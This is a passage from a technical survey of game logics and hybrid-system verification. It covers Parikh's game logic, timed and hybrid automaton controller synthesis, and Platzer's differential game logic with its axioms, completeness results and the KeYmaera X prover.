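Angel can get across because she knows which bridge is safe, but she can't be sure of reaching a place that only bridge a leads to.

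Sabotage lets players record in the middle of a loop that they must repeat it, and so imitate the jumps of the μ-calculus. The extended logic can express exactly what the μ-calculus can, sometimes with much shorter formulas. For example, the shortest known μ-calculus formula stating that a walker can cross each of k bridges exactly once lists every possible order, and ten bridges have 3,628,800 orders. The length of the sabotage formula grows only in proportion to k.

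The match in expressive power also allowed Abou El Wafa and Platzer to carry completeness over from the μ-calculus. They used older completeness theorems that don't depend on Clo, then replaced each sabotage action in the new axioms with an ordinary atomic game that doesn't occur in the formula being proved. This gave them extra axioms in Parikh's own language, and with these his calculus proves every valid formula of game logic. To their knowledge, the extended calculus was the only complete one for the logic. Parikh's conjecture would follow if the extra axioms could be eliminated from every proof.

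| Calculus | Formulas | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Parikh's, without the dual axiom | Game logic without duals | Yes |
| Parikh's | Game logic without loops | Yes |
| Parikh's | All of game logic | Open as of December 2025 |
| Parikh's plus the rewritten sabotage axioms | All of game logic | Yes |
| Parikh's plus the sabotage axioms | Game logic with sabotage | Yes |

The open case doesn't cast doubt on any proof in Parikh's calculus, because the calculus is easy to check for soundness. It also doesn't affect dGL's completeness theorem, which is relative to a base logic.

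### More than two players

Parikh also considered games with many players. To determine what one player can guarantee, he treated all the others as a single opponent. He applied this to a method for sharing a cake among n people. One person cuts a slice, and the others may each trim it in turn. The last person to trim it takes it and leaves, or the cutter does if nobody trims it. The method works if each person has a strategy that secures a fair share whatever the others do. The proof uses the invariant that anyone still waiting after k rounds can make sure that enough cake remains for n − k people.

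In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, the model contains the rules of the game. It lists the moves each agent has in each state, and the agents may move at the same time. A formula names a group of agents and a condition on the whole course of play. For example, ⟨⟨follower⟩⟩□safe means that the follower has a strategy that keeps "safe" true forever, whatever the other agents do. Game logic instead writes the game into the formula, so one formula can compare two games, such as one in which the controller chooses first and one in which it chooses second. But goals in game logic concern only the final state, so lasting safety requires a Demonic loop, as in the car game.

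### What the logic lacks for physical control

The car game can be written in Parikh's syntax as ((g ∪ h); (k ∩ m); dᵈ)×, where the atomic games g and h are one car's two accelerations, k and m are the other's, and d is the motion that follows. But the logic does not fix what atomic games do, and a valid formula must be true under every interpretation of them, including one in which d makes the cars collide whatever the drivers chose. So the logic cannot prove that the follower is safe without assumptions about d, and these help only as far as propositions can describe the motion.

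The propositions of Parikh's game logic cannot exactly describe a physical system's positions and speeds. Any formula that is true at some state of a model is also true at some state of a finite model, so no formula can force these quantities to range over the real numbers. The logic also lacks arithmetic, so it cannot express a braking distance such as v²/(2B).

*First-Order Game Logic and Modal Mu-Calculus* (2022) replaces atomic propositions with statements about the values of variables. There, game logic and the μ-calculus have the same expressive power, presumably because variables can supply the memory that propositional games lack. Variables alone do not describe the motion between two decisions, so the logic also needs differential equations such as x′ = v and v′ = a as moves in the game.

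## Controller synthesis as a game on timed and hybrid automata, from 1995

Parikh's logic has no clocks or motion. In the 1990s computer scientists added both to discrete games, but they started from automata and wanted an algorithm for controller synthesis. Such an algorithm takes a model and a goal, and either outputs a controller that reaches the goal against every behaviour of the environment or reports that none exists. *On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers for Timed Systems* (Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis, 1995) solved this problem for systems whose only continuous quantities are clocks.

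### Clocks, locations and owners

A finite automaton consists of locations and transitions between them. A timed automaton, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in 1990, adds clocks that all run at rate 1. A transition can have a guard, such as x ≥ 3, and can reset clocks to zero. A location can have a condition such as x ≤ 5, which forces the automaton to leave before the clock passes 5. The automata literature calls this condition an invariant, but it works like dGL's evolution domain. A hybrid automaton replaces the clocks with variables that follow differential equations, which may differ between locations.

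The designer turns an automaton into a game by assigning each transition to the controller or the environment. The controller can take one of its transitions or wait, and the environment can interrupt the wait at any moment, so the players do not take turns.

Waiting can be the best move. In an example from Maler and colleagues, a runner has to cross one of two bridges before a deadline, and an opponent must block one of them within a fixed time. Suppose she needs 10 seconds to reach the junction and 12 more to cross a bridge and finish, and the opponent has 15 seconds to choose. The opponent can block whichever bridge she picks at 10 seconds, but if she waits until 15 seconds, she can take the open one and finish at 27. She can guarantee a win only if the deadline is later than that.

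### The controllable predecessor

The algorithm works backward, using an operator π. Without clocks, π(A) is the set of states from which the controller can force the next state into A. From each of these states it has a command for which every possible response of the environment leads into A. To find out where the controller can keep the system inside a safe set F forever:

1. Start with W₀ = F.
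2. Compute Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∩ π(Wᵢ), which removes the states where every command risks leaving Wᵢ.
3. Stop when a round removes nothing.

Wᵢ contains the states from which the controller can stay in F for at least i steps. The sets only shrink, so the procedure must stop if there are finitely many states. Every remaining state has a command that keeps the system in the final set, and these commands make up the strategy. No controller can win from the other states, even with unlimited memory. If the goal is to reach a set rather than stay in one, the procedure starts from that set and adds states: Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ π(Wᵢ).

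With clocks, the definition has to allow for waiting and interruptions. According to Bouyer and Chevalier, in *On the Control of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, a state is in π(A) if at least one of these holds:

- The controller can wait for some time t ≥ 0 and then take one of its transitions into A, and no transition that the environment could take up to and including that moment leads outside A.
- If the controller only waits, the state is in A from some moment on, and no transition that the environment could take along the way leads outside A.

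### A train and a gate

A train sends a signal and reaches a level crossing between 3 and 5 minutes later. The gate needs 1 minute to close. Clock x starts at zero when the signal arrives. The controller chooses when the gate moves from "open" to "closing", and the environment chooses when the train arrives, at any time with 3 ≤ x ≤ 5. The controller loses if the train arrives before the gate has closed.

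A second clock, y, times the gate. It matters only through x − y, which is the reading of x when the gate started to move. The backward computation starts from all states in which no accident has happened:

| Set | Gate open | Gate closing | Gate closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₀ | any x | any x and y | any x |
| W₁ | x < 3 | x − y ≤ 2 | any x |
| W₂ | x ≤ 2 | x − y ≤ 2 | any x |
| W₃ | x ≤ 2 | x − y ≤ 2 | any x |

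The first round removes the open states with x ≥ 3, because the train could arrive immediately. It also removes the closing states where the gate started moving after minute 2, because x would reach 3 before the gate was down.

Round two removes the open states with x between 2 and 3. If the controller closes the gate there, it enters a closing state that round one removed, and if it waits, x reaches 3. Round three removes nothing, so the computation stops. While the gate is open, the controller wins exactly when x ≤ 2, and it can start closing the gate at any moment up to minute 2.

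The latest arrival time, 5, doesn't affect the answer, because a late train is no danger. Here the controller wins if the train arrives at the instant the gate finishes closing. If that counted as a loss, the condition would be x < 2.

### Why the computation stops, and when it is hard

Maler and colleagues proved that the rounds come to an end, even though a clock has infinitely many possible readings. All the sets that arise have boundaries of the form x = c or x − y = c, where c is a whole number no larger than the largest constant in the model. Only finitely many such sets exist, and π always turns one into another. This is why the boundary in the train example moved from 3 to 2 without stopping at a fraction.

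The number of sets grows quickly with the number of clocks. Bouyer and Chevalier report that deciding whether the controller can win is EXPTIME-complete for both safety and reachability, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. They also note that the extracted strategy may be impossible to carry out. Suppose the gate motor accepts commands only when x > 1, and the computed rule is to close the gate as soon as x exceeds 1. There is no first moment after x = 1, so the gate never closes under this rule. An implementable version must use a specific later time, such as x = 1.5.

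Stronger goals make synthesis harder. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes conditions on whole runs, such as "after every train, the gate eventually opens again". Synthesis for LTL goals on timed automata takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Adding deadlines to the formula, as in "opens again within 5 minutes", makes the problem undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. It becomes decidable if the designer fixes in advance how many clocks the controller has and which constants it can compare them with.

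These results also assume that the controller sees everything. If it cannot observe some of the environment's actions, even reaching a goal on a timed automaton is undecidable. Restricting the controller to discrete time makes the problem easier. De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin, in *Games of Imperfect Information*, show that control is then decidable without full observation, even for automata whose variables change at uncertain rates.

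### An HJI computation in every round

Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, extended the backward scheme to nonlinear differential equations. Both players can switch modes in their model, and both can also steer continuously. Each round starts from a candidate safe set W and computes:

- P₁, the states in W where the controller can force a jump that stays in W
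- P₂, the states outside W, together with those where the environment may be able to jump out of W
- the states from which the environment can steer the system into P₂ before the controller brings it to P₁

The algorithm removes the states in the last group from W and repeats. In round two of the train example, P₁ contains the open states with x ≤ 2 and P₂ those with x ≥ 3. From the open state with x = 2.5, the clock reaches P₂ without passing through P₁, so the algorithm removes that state.

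The last group takes the most computation because it requires solving two linked HJI equations. One equation grows P₂ backward in time and the other grows P₁, and each set stops growing where it meets the other. The theorem behind this step assumes that the solutions are smooth and converge, although value functions often have kinks. Grid methods also bring back the limit on dimensions. Tomlin and colleagues prove that if the rounds stop, the result is the largest set in which the controller can keep the system, but they don't prove that the rounds stop.

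One example is an automated highway on which cars drive in tightly spaced platoons. The controller sets the acceleration of one platoon and must keep it from ever hitting the platoon ahead, whose acceleration is unknown. In an emergency, cars within a platoon may bump into each other at up to about 3 m/s, and the model treats these collisions as sudden jumps in speed. The continuous state has only three variables (the follower's speed, the gap and the relative speed), but the jumps and the speed limits give the automaton 36 discrete states.

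### Richer motion with a guaranteed answer

Other researchers looked for classes of models that allow more than clocks but still have a synthesis algorithm that always terminates. Each class excludes something a designer might want.

In a rectangular game, the rate of each variable lies between two constants, as for a clock that may gain or lose 1%. Henzinger, Horowitz and Majumdar showed in *Rectangular hybrid games* (1999) how to compute the winning states and strategies for any LTL goal, provided that every transition that changes a variable's range of rates also resets that variable. Without this condition even reachability is undecidable, as Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues showed for systems without an opponent in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998).

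Resets are a serious restriction for vehicles. Henzinger and Majumdar note in *Symbolic Model Checking for Rectangular Hybrid Systems* that rectangular motion can approximate nonlinear motion as closely as desired. For a braking car, a model could split the speed into bands, with the position changing at 20 to 30 m/s in one band and 10 to 20 m/s in the next. But the position's range of rates changes between bands, so the rule would require resetting the position, which would erase the car's location from the model.

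In rectangular games, the controller also cannot choose how long it waits. In the train example, it could close the gate at the signal but could not plan to close it at minute 2. If the controller can choose the moment, the problem is undecidable even with the resets. A practical compromise is a controller that acts at fixed intervals. The safety problem for rectangular automata is then decidable if the interval is known in advance, but undecidable if the algorithm also has to find the interval.

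O-minimal games allow much richer motion, including polynomial and exponential curves, but every jump must reset every continuous variable to a value that doesn't depend on its old one. The train model breaks this rule because x must keep its value when the gate starts to close. "O-minimal" means that every set of numbers the model's formulas can define is a finite union of intervals. This excludes a quantity that oscillates forever, since the times at which it is positive form infinitely many intervals. These games are decidable if the arithmetic that describes them is. Arithmetic with addition and multiplication of real numbers is decidable, but whether it remains so when exponentials are included is a long-standing open question.

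In *Specifications for decidable hybrid games*, Vladimerou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2011) avoid the full resets with a class they call STORMED, an acronym of its conditions. Some quantity, such as elapsed time or fuel used, must grow throughout the motion and stay within a fixed range wherever jumps are possible. The guards of different transitions must also lie a minimum distance apart. Together these conditions limit the number of jumps in any run. If each jump needs at least 1 km of progress and the manoeuvre covers 20 km, about 20 jumps are possible. The class excludes controllers that must make decisions forever, like the one in the car game.

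The example is an aircraft that joins the path of another on its way to land. It may speed up, slow down or hold its speed before its final turn. The transitions for these three options share one guard, which seems to violate the distance condition. The conclusion still holds, because the proof needs only o-minimality and a limit on the number of jumps, and no run of the model has more than three jumps.

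| Class | Motion | Main restriction | Can an algorithm decide who wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed | Clocks at rate 1 | No other continuous quantities | Yes |
| Rectangular | Rates between constants | Resets when rates change; the controller can't limit its waits | Yes |
| Rectangular, sampled | Rates between constants | The controller acts only at fixed, known intervals | Yes, for safety |
| O-minimal | Polynomial and other non-oscillating curves | Every jump resets every variable | Yes, if the arithmetic is decidable |
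| STORMED | As for o-minimal, with steady progress in one direction | Limited number of jumps | Yes, if the arithmetic is decidable |
| General hybrid | Nonlinear, steered by both players | None of the above | Not in general; the rounds may not stop |

### UPPAAL TIGA and UPPAAL Stratego

The best-known tools in this line belong to the UPPAAL family, which began as a checker for timed automata. UPPAAL TIGA, from 2005, solves games on timed automata. It works forward from the initial state and applies the backward step only to states it has already found, so it can ignore parts of the model that no play reaches. Cassez, Larsen and colleagues apply this kind of synthesis to an industrial case in *An Introduction to Automatic Synthesis of Discrete and Timed Controllers*.

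UPPAAL Stratego, which a group at Aalborg University presented in 2015, adds a search for good strategies among the safe ones. It first computes a strategy that permits every safe move. It then assigns probabilities to the environment's choices, simulates many runs and uses reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted moves. In the train example, every closing time up to minute 2 is safe. If the train is equally likely to arrive at any time from 3 to 5 minutes after the signal, closing at the signal blocks the road for an average of 4 minutes before the train comes, and closing at minute 2 blocks it for an average of 2. Learning should settle near minute 2. The safety guarantee covers the worst case, but the short average blocking time is only an estimate from simulations.

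Since version 5, released in 2023, the main UPPAAL program has included the functions of both tools. Its exact game solver still works on clocks. Stratego can simulate differential equations, but guaranteeing safety for such systems requires another method. Researchers have since used Stratego to build shields for learned controllers.

### Algorithms compared with proofs

For a model in a decidable class, the answer is automatic, as with an HJI grid, and also exact. The train computation found the number 2 by itself. In dGL someone has to propose the condition, but its numbers can stay symbols. If e is the earliest arrival time and g the gate's closing time, the following says that closing now is safe:

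x + g ≤ e → ⟨t := 0; {x′ = 1, t′ = 1 & t ≤ g}ᵈ⟩ (t < g → x < e)

Demon decides when to stop the clock. If the gate is still moving at that moment, less than g minutes have passed, so x is still below e.

The backward computation also fails to finish for some games that are easy to reason about. Suppose Demon names a whole number n, and Angel then repeatedly subtracts 1, trying to reach 0. The computation adds the state with n = 1 after one round, n = 2 after two rounds, and so on. It can add the state before Demon's choice only after it has covered every n, which takes infinitely many rounds. A proof by induction covers every n at once. Platzer shows that the computation can need far more rounds than this for hybrid games, whereas for hybrid systems without an opponent, rounds numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on are always enough.

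According to Platzer, most earlier work on hybrid games fixed one pattern, a loop in which a discrete controller faces a continuous plant. In dGL, either player's choices and loops can be nested in any order. A dGL game can therefore imitate a timed game by having Angel announce in each round how long she intends to wait, after which Demon either lets that time pass or interrupts earlier. However, Tomlin and colleagues' automata allow steering during continuous motion, which the original dGL lacks, and an automaton game can have an LTL goal about a run that never ends.

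## Proving that a winning strategy exists

For timed automata, an algorithm can compute the winning region in finitely many steps. For hybrid games, the same computation may not finish even after infinitely many steps, so dGL relies on finite proofs instead.

### Why the computation does not finish

Take a game with a single number x:

⟨(x := x + 1; (x′ = 1)ᵈ ∪ x := x − 1)∗⟩ (0 ≤ x ∧ x < 1)

In each round Angel either subtracts 1 from x or adds 1 to it. If she adds, Demon may then let x grow for as long as he likes. Angel decides when to stop and wins if x is then at least 0 and below 1.

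Angel can win from every starting value. While x is negative, she adds 1, and once x is 0 or more, she subtracts 1 until it drops below 1. From −2.5, three additions bring her to 0.5 if Demon never uses his move. If he lets x grow to 1,000.5, she then needs 1,000 subtractions.

The backward computation starts from the goal and, at each step, adds the states from which Angel can enter the region found so far.

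| Steps | Region found so far |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ≤ x < 1 |
| 1 | 0 ≤ x < 2 |
| n | 0 ≤ x < n + 1 |
| All finite numbers of steps | x ≥ 0 |
| One step after those | x ≥ −1 |
| n steps after those | x ≥ −n |
| A second infinite run | Every real number |

No negative number enters the region during the first run. For example, adding 1 to −0.5 gives 0.5, but Demon can then push x past n + 1, however large n is. Adding 1 becomes a safe move only once the region has no upper bound.

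Mathematicians use ordinals to number steps beyond the finite ones. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The first ordinal after all of these is ω · 2, where this computation stops. Every play of the game is still finite, but the computation needs infinitely many steps to establish that Angel wins, because she has no bound on the number of rounds when she starts.

Small changes to a game can greatly change the ordinal. If Angel's first option is x := 1 instead of x := x + 1, ω + 1 steps are enough. Platzer also constructs a game with N counters that Angel must bring below zero. She may decrease a counter by 1 only when the counter beneath it is negative, and Demon then increases the counter beneath it by any amount. This game takes ω^N steps.

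These ordinals are needed because stopping at ω and counting every other state as lost would deny Angel a win in the game above from −2.5, from which she has an obvious winning strategy.

Platzer's general result is that, for every ordinal below the Church–Kleene ordinal, some hybrid game needs more steps than that ordinal. An ordinal can be thought of as the length of an ordered list, possibly infinite, in which nobody can keep moving to earlier entries forever. The Church–Kleene ordinal is the smallest ordinal for which no list of that length has an order simple enough for a computer program to decide which of any two entries comes first.

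The proof turns each computable well-ordering into a game. In every round Demon must move to an earlier element, and Angel wins when Demon reaches the first one, which must eventually happen. The backward computation works through the elements in order, so it takes at least as many steps as the ordering is long. Therefore, no computable ordinal is large enough to number the steps for all hybrid games.

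### The axioms

The dGL calculus extends Parikh's axioms with axioms for assignments and differential equations. Each axiom handles one operator, and most replace a game with simpler ones.

| Axiom | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | [α]P ↔ ¬⟨α⟩¬P | Demon can force P exactly when Angel cannot force its opposite |
| Assignment | ⟨x := e⟩P(x) ↔ P(e) | Nobody has a choice, so P must hold for the new value |
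| Differential equation | ⟨x′ = f(x)⟩P(x) ↔ ∃t ≥ 0 P(y(t)) | Angel picks the duration t; y is the solution that starts at x |
| Test | ⟨?Q⟩P ↔ Q ∧ P | Angel must pass the test, and the state stays the same |
| Choice | ⟨α ∪ β⟩P ↔ ⟨α⟩P ∨ ⟨β⟩P | Angel needs a winning strategy in only one of the two games |
| Sequence | ⟨α; β⟩P ↔ ⟨α⟩⟨β⟩P | Angel must finish α in a state from which she wins β |
| Loop unfolding | ⟨α∗⟩P ↔ P ∨ ⟨α⟩⟨α∗⟩P | Angel either stops now or plays a round and faces the loop again |
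| Duality | ⟨αᵈ⟩P ↔ ¬⟨α⟩¬P | Angel takes over Demon's role in α |

Together, determinacy and duality give ⟨αᵈ⟩P ↔ [α]P. If Angel controls how long x grows, ⟨x′ = 1⟩ x ≥ 5 becomes ∃t ≥ 0 (x + t ≥ 5), which is always true. If Demon controls it, ⟨(x′ = 1)ᵈ⟩ x ≥ 5 becomes ∀t ≥ 0 (x + t ≥ 5), which is true only if x is already at least 5.

The differential equation axiom requires a solution that a formula can express, and many equations have no such solution. For these, the calculus can use dL's existing rules, such as differential invariants, which prove that a condition stays true from how the motion changes it. For example, x never decreases under x′ = x², because x² is never negative.

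The table has no axiom for evolution domains because games can express them. If Angel must stay inside Q while x follows an equation, the equivalent game first lets her follow the equation freely. Demon then copies the final state and runs the copy backward for as long as he likes. Angel loses if the copy stops outside Q at a time after the start. If she ever left Q, Demon can rewind to that moment. A hybrid system cannot do this because it has no opponent to search for the violation.

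### Two rules and the loop invariant

Besides ordinary first-order logic, whose arithmetic of real numbers is decidable, the calculus has two rules that are specific to games:

- **Monotonicity:** from P → Q, infer ⟨α⟩P → ⟨α⟩Q. This is Parikh's rule unchanged.
- **Fixpoint:** from P ∨ ⟨α⟩Q → Q, infer ⟨α∗⟩P → Q.

The premise of the fixpoint rule means that the region Q contains the goal P and every state from which Angel can enter Q in one round. Her winning region for the loop is the smallest region with this property, so it lies inside Q. The rule thus limits where Angel can win, which is needed to prove that Demon wins.

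The loop invariant rule follows from it. Given J → [α]J, which means that Demon can restore J in every round, the aim is J → [α∗]J:

1. Reversing the given implication yields ¬[α]J → ¬J.
2. By determinacy, ¬[α]J is equivalent to ⟨α⟩¬J, so ⟨α⟩¬J → ¬J.
3. Since ¬J → ¬J is trivially true, ¬J ∨ ⟨α⟩¬J → ¬J.
4. The fixpoint rule, with ¬J for both P and Q, gives ⟨α∗⟩¬J → ¬J.
5. Reversing this and applying determinacy again gives J → [α∗]J.

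For a controller played by Angel, duality turns this into a rule for Demonic loops: from J → ⟨α⟩J, infer J → ⟨α×⟩J. If J also implies the goal P, monotonicity gives J → ⟨α×⟩P. In the turn-based version of the pursuit example, this argument with r > 1 as J proved that the controller could keep the vehicle away from the obstacle.

### A complete proof

The formula that Platzer calls the dual filibuster is a short test of these rules:

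x = 0 → ⟨(x := 0 ∪ x := 1)×⟩ x = 0

Angel sets x to 0 or 1 in each round, Demon decides when to stop, and Angel wants x to be 0 at the end. Demon can delay for as long as he likes, but the rules force him to stop eventually. The proof has seven lines:

| | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 0 → 0 = 0 ∨ 1 = 0 | Arithmetic |
| 2 | x = 0 → ⟨x := 0⟩ x = 0 ∨ ⟨x := 1⟩ x = 0 | Assignment, twice |
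| 3 | x = 0 → ⟨x := 0 ∪ x := 1⟩ x = 0 | Choice |
| 4 | x = 0 → ¬⟨x := 0 ∩ x := 1⟩ ¬(x = 0) | Duality |
| 5 | x = 0 → [x := 0 ∩ x := 1] x = 0 | Determinacy |
| 6 | x = 0 → [(x := 0 ∩ x := 1)∗] x = 0 | Loop invariant x = 0 |
| 7 | x = 0 → ⟨(x := 0 ∪ x := 1)×⟩ x = 0 | Duality |

Line 4 uses the fact that x := 0 ∩ x := 1 is the same game as x := 0 ∪ x := 1 with the players swapped. (Swapping the players doesn't affect an assignment, because an assignment contains no choice.) The proof also contains Angel's strategy. In line 1, only the left half of the "or" is true, and that half comes from the move x := 0, so Angel plays x := 0 every time.

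### Proving that Angel reaches a goal

An invariant can show that something stays true, but in the game with x and the interval from 0 to 1, Angel controls the loop and has to make progress. The calculus handles such goals with a placeholder p, which stands for an arbitrary region. Applied to this game, the method starts from a statement that no longer contains any game:

Suppose p(x) holds whenever 0 ≤ x < 1, or p(x − 1) holds, or p(x + 1 + t) holds for all t ≥ 0. Then p(x) holds for every x.

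This is true because the first two conditions put every x ≥ 0 in p, one interval at a time, and the third then adds all x ≥ −1, then all x ≥ −2, and so on. If we substitute Angel's winning region for p, the three conditions become the loop unfolding axiom for this game, so they hold, and the conclusion becomes the claim that Angel wins from every x.

The argument reaches the same result as the computation with ω · 2 steps, but it uses ordinary induction twice and fits in a paragraph. Platzer gives a full derivation for the variant with x := 1.

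### Laws that fail for games

Many axioms of dL reappear in dGL, but others are unsound for games. Platzer identifies these and gives a counterexample for each.

| Law for hybrid systems | Game in which it fails | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| K: [α](P → Q) → ([α]P → [α]Q) | (x := 1 ∩ x := 0); y := 0 | From a valid P → Q, infer [α]P → [α]Q |
| Necessitation: from P, infer [α]P | (?false)ᵈ | The monotonicity rule |
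| Vacuity: P → [α]P if α changes no variable of P | y := 0; (?y = 1)ᵈ | The same law with [α]true as an extra assumption |
| Barcan: ⟨α⟩∃n P → ∃n ⟨α⟩P, with n not in α | (y′ = 1)ᵈ | The reverse implication |
| Induction axiom: [α∗](P → [α]P) → (P → [α∗]P) | (x := a; a := 0) ∩ x := 0 | The loop invariant rule |
| Harel's convergence axiom, described below | (x := x − y; y := 0) ∩ x := x − 1 | Harel's convergence rule |

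For K, let P be x = 1 and Q be y = 1. Demon can make P → Q true by choosing x := 0, because P is then false. He can make P true by choosing x := 1. But he can't make Q true, since the game always ends with y = 0. As in the corridor game, the first two goals need different strategies, and Demon can follow only one. Platzer's example is a robot football team that can make sure it scores on every pass by never passing, and can also make sure that it passes, but these two abilities don't give it a way to score.

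The Barcan law fails because of the order of choices. Suppose Demon controls how long y grows. However long he chooses, some number n is at least y afterwards, so ⟨(y′ = 1)ᵈ⟩ ∃n (n ≥ y) is true. But ∃n ⟨(y′ = 1)ᵈ⟩ n ≥ y is false, because n must be fixed before Demon moves and he can let y grow beyond it. Similarly, Angel can guarantee that a loop will finish without being able to guarantee in advance how many rounds it will take.

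Necessitation and vacuity fail in differential game logic because a player can lose before the game ends. In (?false)ᵈ, Demon has to pass an impossible test, so he loses whatever his goal is, even if it is "true". In dL, by contrast, runs that fail a test don't count against a box formula.

The induction axiom and the loop invariant rule look similar, but the difference between them matters in practice. Suppose the game in the table starts with x = 1 and a = 1, and let P be x = 1. If Demon chooses x := 0 in every round, then whenever Angel stops, either x = 0 or no round has taken place and a is still 1. P → [α]P is true in both cases, so the axiom's first assumption holds. But Demon can set x to 1 only once, because doing so sets a to 0. Angel therefore wins by playing one round, then a second only if x is still 1. The loop invariant rule does not apply here because it requires P → [α]P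 in all states, and this formula is false when x = 1 and a = 0.

Under Harel's convergence axiom, Angel can bring a measure of the distance to her goal down to 0 if Demon can steer the loop so that, however many rounds have passed, she is able to lower the measure by 1 in the next round. Suppose x is the measure, the game starts with x = 2 and y = 1, and Demon chooses between x := x − 1 and x := x − y; y := 0 in each round. If he always chooses x := x − 1, y stays 1 and either option would lower x by 1 in the next round, so the axiom's assumption is true. But if he always chooses x := x − y; y := 0, x falls to 1 and then never changes, so Angel cannot bring it down to 0.

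The corresponding rule requires the measure to decrease by 1 from every state where it is positive, so the rule remains sound. It is of limited use for games because the number of rounds must have a finite bound at the start. It cannot prove that a winning strategy exists for the first game in this section, in which Demon decides how large x becomes.

### Relative completeness

Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no calculus with computer-checkable proofs can prove every valid formula of dL or dGL. Logicians therefore ask whether a calculus would be complete if it could use the valid formulas of some base logic as extra axioms.

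Platzer calls a base logic expressive if every dGL formula has an equivalent formula in it. He also requires that the calculus can prove each statement about a differential equation equivalent to its translation into the base logic. He proves that, given both conditions, the calculus can derive every valid dGL formula from valid formulas of the base logic. One suitable base logic is a μ-calculus whose only programs are differential equations. Another uses discrete steps instead, as in Euler's method for solving differential equations numerically.

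Earlier completeness proofs for programs handled safety first, then termination, then everything else. That order doesn't work for games, because the dual operator turns safety questions into termination questions and vice versa. The termination part also relied on counting rounds, and a suitable count may not exist for games. Platzer proves all cases together by working from complicated games to simpler ones. A formula counts as simpler if its games are simpler, even if the formula is longer. For instance, the choice axiom replaces ⟨β ∪ γ⟩P with the longer formula ⟨β⟩P ∨ ⟨γ⟩P, which no longer contains the choice.

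Loops need the most care. The proof that Demon can keep P true in β∗ uses his entire winning region, [β∗]P, as the invariant. He can always stay inside this region, and some formula of the base logic describes it because that logic is expressive. The proof for Angel's loops uses the placeholder p and needs no such formula.

These results do not give an algorithm for proving that a winning strategy exists. The invariant in the completeness proof only translates the original question into the base logic, where deciding validity is at least as hard as in dGL. Someone still has to find a useful invariant, which is a short formula that makes the remaining arithmetic easy. The theorem does guarantee that no rule for choices, duals or loops is missing. If an attempt to prove a true claim fails, the cause is an unsuitable invariant, an unproved fact about a differential equation, or some other unproved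 formula of the base logic.

For games without loops and for games without duals, the calculus is complete relative to a smaller base logic, dL. The result for games without duals also shows that dL does not need the convergence rule, which its earlier completeness proof used.

### dGL expresses more than dL

Every dL formula is also a dGL formula that contains no dual operator, and it has the same meaning in both logics. Platzer proves that some dGL formulas that use the dual operator have no equivalent in dL.

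The proof uses a game in which Demon and Angel take turns naming real numbers. Angel wins if, after finitely many turns, the numbers named so far satisfy a given condition. Stating in first-order logic that Angel has a winning strategy would require an infinitely long formula, ∀y₀ ∃y₁ ∀y₂ ∃y₃ and so on. In dGL, one loop is enough, in which Demon and then Angel each pick a number by letting a variable rise and then fall for as long as they like, and an assignment encodes each new number in a single variable that stores the whole sequence.

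With this loop, dGL can define every inductive relation over the real numbers, meaning every relation that can be built in stages from a starting set, as winning regions are. dL cannot define all of them, because it can define only the relations that first-order formulas can define when they can also encode sequences as single numbers.

dGL is also close to the μ-calculus. Platzer's translation into the μ-calculus of differential equations turns each loop into a recursion and needs only two recursion variables. Abou El Wafa and Platzer later proved that, in the first-order setting, game logic can express as much as the full μ-calculus.

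### The KeYmaera X prover

The theorem prover KeYmaera X can be used to carry out dGL proofs by computer. Its design is based on a method that *Uniform Substitution for Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2018) extended from dL to games. A textbook axiom such as ⟨α ∪ β⟩P ↔ ⟨α⟩P ∨ ⟨β⟩P is a template for infinitely many formulas. A program that fills in templates needs a separate check for each template, and a mistake in any check could let it prove something false. KeYmaera X instead stores each axiom as one ordinary formula containing symbols for unspecified games and conditions. A single operation, uniform substitution, replaces these symbols everywhere at once.

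The substitution has to check for clashes between variables. For example, (∃y q) → q is valid if q is a symbol that doesn't depend on y, but replacing q with y = 0 would give (∃y y = 0) → y = 0, which is false when y = 1, so the prover must reject the replacement. Since this check exists in only one place, the code that soundness depends on is small. According to Platzer, uniform substitution helped reduce this code to 2% of its size in the previous prover, KeYmaera, and supporting games took only about 10 more lines. Adding games to KeYmaera had taken months, although he notes that the comparison isn't quite fair because KeYmaera used a different kind of game logic.

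## Modelling other agents and a worked car-following proof

KeYmaera X can confirm that a proof about a game is correct, but not that the game accurately models real traffic. The modeller has to decide which player makes each choice, and in what order. One misplaced operator can make a safety claim provable for a reason unrelated to how well the controller drives.

### Assigning choices to players

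When the claim is about safety, the usual assignment leaves Angel only the controller's own actions:

| Choice | Player | Written |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's action | Angel | a := A ∪ a := −b |
| Another agent's action | Demon | c := C ∩ c := −B |
| A disturbance of unknown size | Demon | (z := ∗; ?(−D ≤ z ≤ D))ᵈ |
| The time until the next decision | Demon | {… & t ≤ T}ᵈ |
| The number of rounds | Demon | (…)× |

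The assignment z := ∗, which abbreviates z′ = 1; z′ = −1, lets a player set z to any real number. When the dual operator encloses this assignment and a test, Demon picks the number and loses if it fails the test. With the test −D ≤ z ≤ D, a crosswind of strength at most D can enter the motion as v′ = a + z. Since z stays constant until the round ends, this model cannot represent a gust that reverses between two decisions of the controller.

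Platzer points out that it makes no difference whether Demon fixes the duration of the motion before it starts or stops it while it is running, because the differential equation has only one solution from each state and neither player can do anything else while it runs.

Giving a disturbance to Demon is a modelling decision. According to Platzer, a probabilistic model can be better if there is good information about the environment's behaviour. Without it, made-up probabilities would bias the result, and a worst-case opponent avoids that bias.

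If the controller chooses second, it knows exactly what the other agent will do until the round ends. A real controller that measures the other agent's acceleration with a delay does not know this.

### WALL·E and EVE

Platzer's example of two robots shows how much the order can matter. WALL·E and EVE move along a line. WALL·E, played by Demon, has position p, speed v and acceleration u. EVE, played by Angel, has position e, speed f and acceleration g. She wants to stay within distance 1 of him:

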